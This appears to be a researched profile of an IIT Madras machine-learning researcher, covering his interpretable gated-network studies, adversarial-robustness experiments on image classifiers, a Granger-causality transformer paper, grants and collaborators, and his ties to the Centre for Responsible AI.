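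They repeated the test with Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They kept the labels of five classes and made the other five harder by splitting each into five groups and randomly relabelling the groups. Again, more paths were active for the easy classes. Yadav and colleagues regard this as a weakness of gradient descent, the usual training method, because it gives more of the network to the easier task.

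They argue that the DLGN is a faithful substitute for studying ReLU networks, partly because the two have similar accuracy. Their accuracy was similar with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where the DLGN scored 73.2% and the ReLU network 72.2%. With the much larger ResNet-110, the DLGN scored lower than the ReLU network, with 89% compared to 94% on CIFAR-10 and 67% compared to 73% on CIFAR-100.

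### Finding a decision tree

In *Deep Networks Learn Features from Local Discontinuities in the Label Function*, Banerjee, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2025) hypothesised that training pulls a network's boundaries towards places where the correct label changes abruptly. Photographs don't come with a list of the features a network should learn, so the researchers made artificial data for which they knew those features. An oblique decision tree determined each label through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is x₁ + 2x₂ at least 1?" Each question has a straight boundary, like a DLGN gate, and the correct label can change abruptly there.

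In their main example, the tree had 15 questions about points in 100 dimensions, and the DLGN had 80 gates. They measured the distance between two boundaries on a scale from 0 (identical) to about 1.41 (perpendicular). Before training, the gate closest to each question was about 1.2 away. After training on 30,000 points, every question had a gate within 0.1. Thirteen gates were within 0.3 of the first question, even though that question doesn't help predict the label by itself, because both labels are equally common on either side of its boundary.

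This is the best evidence that gates can have a clear meaning, but 44 of the 80 gates were not within 0.3 of any question. Using more gates didn't solve the problem. In a DLGN with 400 gates, 27 gathered near the first question, while four of the other questions had no gates within 0.3. Banerjee and colleagues attribute this to the greediness of gradient descent, which can push several parts of a network towards the same feature.

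They also used the gates to rebuild the tree. They trained a DLGN, found the largest cluster of similar boundaries and made its centre the first question. Then they split the data by that question and repeated the process on each part, training a new DLGN for every question. They present the method as a demonstration that they understand the DLGN's parameters, not as a new way to learn trees.

| Artificial dataset | DLGN | Tree built from DLGNs | ReLU network |
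|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dimensions | 96.1% | 93.1% | 90.6% |
| 100 dimensions | 94.3% | 88.2% | 82.3% |
| 500 dimensions | 65.1% | 62.5% | 62.1% |

With 500 dimensions, no method tested did much better than guessing. On 20 real datasets in table form, such as census and credit records, the DLGN beat the ReLU network on 18, tied on one and lost on one. It did about as well as random forests, which combine many decision trees, beating them on nine datasets, losing on eight and tying on three. Accuracy is therefore less of an obstacle for the DLGN on tables than on images.

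In slides for the conference talk, Banerjee and colleagues list what they wanted from a network for this research, including easily identified features and accuracy close to that of standard networks. This is closer to the 2020 aim of using the DGN to find out how networks learn. In the paper's appendix, they say they have no insight into why the bent boundaries of ReLU networks might be better than straight ones. An answer would help explain the DLGN's lower accuracy on images.

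### Attacks on the gates

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network fail. If the weight network of a DLGN has a constant input, an attacker can change the output only by changing the gates, which makes the attack's effect easier to trace.

Rao and colleagues used handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST to compare DLGNs after standard training with DLGNs after adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. In the fully connected networks, adversarial training moved many boundaries further from the data, so attacks flipped fewer gates. Switching off the gates with the most distant boundaries significantly reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks, which is evidence that they relied on those gates.

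Attacks also made images activate paths that normally belong to another class. In networks trained to tell 1s from 7s, attacks on images of one digit raised their path overlap with normal images of the other to about 56 times the normal level under standard training, but only about twice the normal level under adversarial training.

The fully connected networks are a poor test of what makes a network robust, however, because adversarial training made them much worse at the task itself:

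| Network, on handwritten digits | Training | Normal images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Standard | 97.7% | 1.6% |
| Fully connected | Adversarial | 66.4% | 49.8% |
| Convolutional | Standard | 98.4% | 0.05% |
| Convolutional | Adversarial | 97.5% | 78.9% |

Some of the differences between the fully connected networks may come from this loss of accuracy. The convolutional results are more convincing. In those networks, attacks again increased the overlap between the gates of different classes, and the increase was smaller after adversarial training.

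Rao and colleagues also produced pictures of what the gates respond to. For each class, they found the gates that were in the same state for more than 90% of its images, then adjusted a blank image until it put those gates in that state. The resulting pictures resembled the class when the gates were chosen using normal images. When attacked images were used instead, the pictures were noise after standard training but resembled the class after adversarial training. These pictures are the closest the research comes to something a non-specialist could understand, but they describe a whole class and do not explain why the network gave a particular answer.

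### Related designs in 2026

All these DLGN studies come from IIT Madras. DLGN also stands for differentiable logic gate network, an unrelated design that learns circuits of logical operations such as AND and OR. A search for the abbreviation can therefore return later papers on that design, such as *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026).

The design in *Sparsely Gated Tiny Linear Experts*, released in June 2026, is closer to the DLGN. It divides the work in a similar way, but in transformers, the networks behind most language models. In some layers, a gating network selects a few linear units from a large pool. A small case study found that the selected units form clusters related by meaning and play a causal part in recalling facts. Unlike the gates in a DLGN, these gates act on signals that earlier layers have already transformed, so their boundaries aren't straight in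 terms of the original input.

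## Collaborators, funded projects and the Centre for Responsible AI

Lakshminarayanan's co-authors changed as he moved between universities, except for Shalabh Bhatnagar, his doctoral supervisor. Bhatnagar co-wrote seven of the nine publications from 2014 to 2020 that Lakshminarayanan lists in *Research Interests*. In 2025, the two published a paper with Mandal on teams of agents.

### Co-authors and students

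At IISc he also worked with others around Bhatnagar, partly on practical problems. Ayush Dubey and Chithralekha Balamurugan co-wrote the crowdsourcing paper with him. He wrote a 2016 paper with Raj Kumar Maity and Sindhu Padakandla on using rewards to shape proto-value functions, which are basis functions computed from how a problem's states connect. In 2017 he and a larger group, including Padakandla and K. Gopinath, used noisy gradient methods to tune Hadoop MapReduce, which splits big data-processing jobs across many computers.

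His work with Csaba Szepesvári in Alberta led to two papers published in 2018. The one on stochastic approximation is his most cited, and Bhatnagar also co-wrote the other, on merging constraints.

At Palakkad his main co-author was Amit Vikram Singh, with whom he developed the path view of neural networks. (The "P. Singh" on DeepAir, a 2019 paper on predicting air quality, is someone else.)

At IIT Madras he has worked mostly with two faculty colleagues, Arun Rajkumar and Harish Guruprasad Ramaswamy. Rajkumar co-authored the 2022 paper that argued for interpretable design and the 2025 study of adversarial attacks. Ramaswamy, whom university pages often list as "Harish Guruprasad", co-authored the papers on half-spaces and decision trees.

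K. M. Shabana is the only PhD student whom public records clearly connect to Lakshminarayanan. Shabana writes in *About me* that the PhD was at IIT Palakkad under his guidance. Prithaj Banerjee, Mahesh Yadav and other co-authors on the recent papers may also have been his students.

### Grants and funded projects

In 2019, while at Palakkad, he received a grant from India's Department of Science and Technology. The government portal India Science and Technology lists him as principal investigator and gives the budget as Rs 1,566,200 (roughly $22,000 at the time). The project's full title refers to new algorithms for deep learning and reinforcement learning "with improved interpretability, scalability, reliability & efficiency". Interpretability was therefore among his stated aims a year before the first paper on neural paths, although the list is too broad to show much about what he planned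 to do.

He worked with Rajkumar and Ramaswamy on a second project before he joined them at IIT Madras. The university's Robert Bosch Centre for Data Science and AI (RBCDSAI) funded it, according to the profile IIT Palakkad published while he worked there. RBCDSAI's *Projects* lists all three as investigators.

The project is about "human-in-the-loop" systems, in which people and software keep adapting to each other. CeRAI's *Paradigms, Interpretable Models, Algorithms for AI-based Human in the Loop Learning* sets out three problems. People change their behaviour in response to a system, sometimes strategically, so past data may be a poor predictor of what they do next. Data may also be missing, or available only as group totals. And when the software intervenes, it should be able to give a reason people can easily understand.

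The intended test case was NPTEL, an Indian programme of free online university courses, where many students don't finish the courses they start. The investigators wanted to find the most common reasons for dropping out and to predict from viewing activity when a student would leave. The software could then offer help, such as a link to a video on a prerequisite topic. They also suggested letting students mark the parts of a video they did not understand. Much of the viewing data was available only in aggregate, so they needed a way to choose help for individuals without individual records.

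This is a harder standard for interpretability than the one in the gate papers, because a student or teacher would have to understand the reason for an intervention. The project description contains plans but no results, and no title on his publication lists mentions NPTEL or dropouts.

AlphaGrep Securities, a trading firm, gave Rs 5.65 crore (56.5 million rupees) to set up the AlphaGrep Quantitative Research Lab at IIT Madras, which studies financial markets, investment management and risk. The Wadhwani School of Data Science and AI's *Our Research Centres* lists Nandan Sudarsanam, Nirav Bhatt, Lakshminarayanan and Arun Ayyar as the lab's leaders. This is the largest sum connected with Lakshminarayanan's name, about 36 times the Palakkad grant, but it funds the whole lab, not his research alone.

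### Software for teaching

Shabana's doctoral research on personalised learning produced two papers with Lakshminarayanan. The first, *CurriculumTutor* (2022), describes an algorithm that teaches a set of related topics and adapts the order of activities to each student. Someone who masters one topic quickly, for example, can move on without practising it further. The paper won the best paper award at AIED 2022, an international conference on AI in education.

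Software of this kind has to know which topic each exercise practises, and labelling thousands of questions by hand is slow. The second paper, from 2023, presents a method for tagging mathematics questions by concept, using explanations written by students. The method is unsupervised, meaning it does not learn from questions that people have already tagged.

These papers are closer to his early research than to his work on gates, because choosing exercises for a student involves a series of decisions, each of which affects what the student is ready for next.

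### Finance and causes in time series

In 2024 he co-wrote a paper on whether deep reinforcement learning is ready to manage investment portfolios. Portfolio management also involves repeated choices, since today's trades determine what the investor holds tomorrow. The paper appeared at CODS-COMAD, an Indian data science conference, as did another on finding causal links in data recorded over time.

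That second paper, *Transformers with Sparse Attention for Granger Causality* (Mahesh, Vashisht and Lakshminarayanan, 2024), starts from an idea that the economist Clive Granger published in 1969. One variable "Granger-causes" another if its past improves predictions of the other's future made from the rest of the data. Suppose forecasts of crop yield have an error variance of 4 when they use past rainfall and temperature, and 8 without rainfall. The Granger causality index for rainfall is the logarithm of the ratio, ln(8/4), or about 0.69. If rainfall made no difference, the index would be zero. A high index does not prove causation, because both variables may depend on something nobody measured.

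The usual method needs a fixed time lag, which is a problem when the delay varies. The monsoon arrives earlier in some years than in others, so the number of weeks between a harvest and the rain that affects it can change. A very long window would include that rain, but would give the model so many past values that it may fit noise.

Mahesh and colleagues tried to let a transformer choose which past moments to use. Their model works in four steps:

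1. It takes the last 20 time steps and calculates attention weights, which measure how much each step contributes to the representation of the others.
2. It adds up the weights that each time step receives and keeps the ten steps with the highest totals.
3. A second attention layer combines the variables at those ten steps to predict the next values.
4. After training, the researchers hide one variable at a time and measure how much the prediction errors grow. This gives the Granger index for each pair of variables.

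They tested it on 80 artificial datasets with known causal links. Each had 150 time steps, four to ten variables, and lags of at most ten steps. They compared the model with standard Granger causality, which uses a linear regression on past values. Their two measures were AUC and F1. AUC is the chance that a method scores a real link above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. F1 combines the share of real links a method finds with the share of its reported links that are real.

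| Variables | AUC, new model | AUC, standard method | F1, new model | F1, standard method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The new model did better on every comparison except F1 with six variables. But the standard method was at a serious disadvantage because Mahesh and colleagues gave it the same 20-step window. With ten variables, that window requires 200 coefficients for each predicted variable, but a 150-step series provides only 130 examples to fit them, so ordinary regression has no unique solution. A ten-step window would have covered every lag in the data with half as many coefficients.

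The way the model chooses time steps also has a problem. Each step can give weight only to itself and earlier steps, so the oldest can receive weight from all 20 steps and the newest only from itself. If every step spread its weight evenly, the oldest would receive a total of about 3.6 and the newest 0.05. The model would then keep the ten oldest steps, which are 11 to 20 steps back, although nothing that far back directly affects the present in these datasets.

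Training could correct this bias. In the published algorithm, however, the first attention layer only ranks the steps, and gradient descent can't adjust its weights through a hard choice of the top ten. Unless the code does something more, the model never learns which steps matter. Its better scores may come from the rest of the design or from the weak comparison. Mahesh and colleagues did not test the model without selecting steps, and they left nonlinear data to future work.

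### The Centre for Responsible AI

The Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) grew out of the Robert Bosch Centre, which also funded the human-in-the-loop project. The Robert Bosch Centre opened in 2017, when Bosch agreed to provide three to four crore rupees (30 to 40 million) a year for five years, as it announced in *Taking the next big leap through basic and applied research* (2017). According to IndiaAI, the government's AI portal, the centre then launched CeRAI, which Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a government minister, inaugurated on 27 April 2023.

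CeRAI calls itself a "virtual interdisciplinary research centre" in *Launches at the Conclave on AI Governance*. It does technical research and aims to become India's standard body for recommending policies on accountable and explainable AI. It launched with three themes: understandable AI, safe AI, and AI and society.

Companies support the centre by joining a consortium. Google was the first "platinum" member and contributed $1 million, according to The Times of India's *IIT Madras opens 'Centre for Responsible AI', Google joins onboard as member* (2023). Ericsson joined at the same level for five years (Ericsson, 2023). Roche later became a "gold" member to work on AI for laboratory diagnostics, BioSpectrum reported.

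Both centres now belong to the Wadhwani School of Data Science and AI, which a former student, Sunil Wadhwani, helped to fund. Balaraman Ravindran, a reinforcement learning researcher, heads CeRAI, the Robert Bosch Centre, the School and its Department of Data Science and AI, according to CeRAI's *Balaraman Ravindran*. Because these bodies overlap, a faculty member can appear on several of their websites without having a separate job at each.

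That seems to be the case for Lakshminarayanan, whose page at the Centre for Responsible AI gives him no title within the centre and lists no papers or projects.

He does have one project elsewhere on the site. CeRAI's *Making-Ai-Understandable* page lists his human-in-the-loop project with Rajkumar and Ramaswamy among its ten projects. But he was already working on it at Palakkad, which he left more than a year and a half before CeRAI opened. CeRAI evidently took it over from the Robert Bosch Centre, along with others such as one on explainable AI in financial technology.

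There is no sign that he has published a paper as part of CeRAI's programme. His work on interpretable networks would fit CeRAI's theme of making AI understandable, but its closest institutional link is to the School, which lists the half-space paper in *Preprints*. Calling the gate research a product of CeRAI would therefore be misleading.

### Public statements on AI policy

Lakshminarayanan does not appear to have made any public statement on AI regulation or the risks of advanced AI. His homepage covers only his appointments and degrees. In related technical papers, he and his co-authors argue for models that are interpretable from the start and study how attacks make networks fail, but they do not take a position on what governments or companies should do.

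Ravindran, by contrast, often writes for newspapers about AI safety and is an author of India's 2025 AI governance guidelines. CeRAI has also published a framework for reporting AI incidents and working papers on consumer rights. Lakshminarayanan is not a named author of any of these, so they are not evidence of his views. Ramaswamy, but not Lakshminarayanan, is named on a CeRAI project about involving the public in AI policy.
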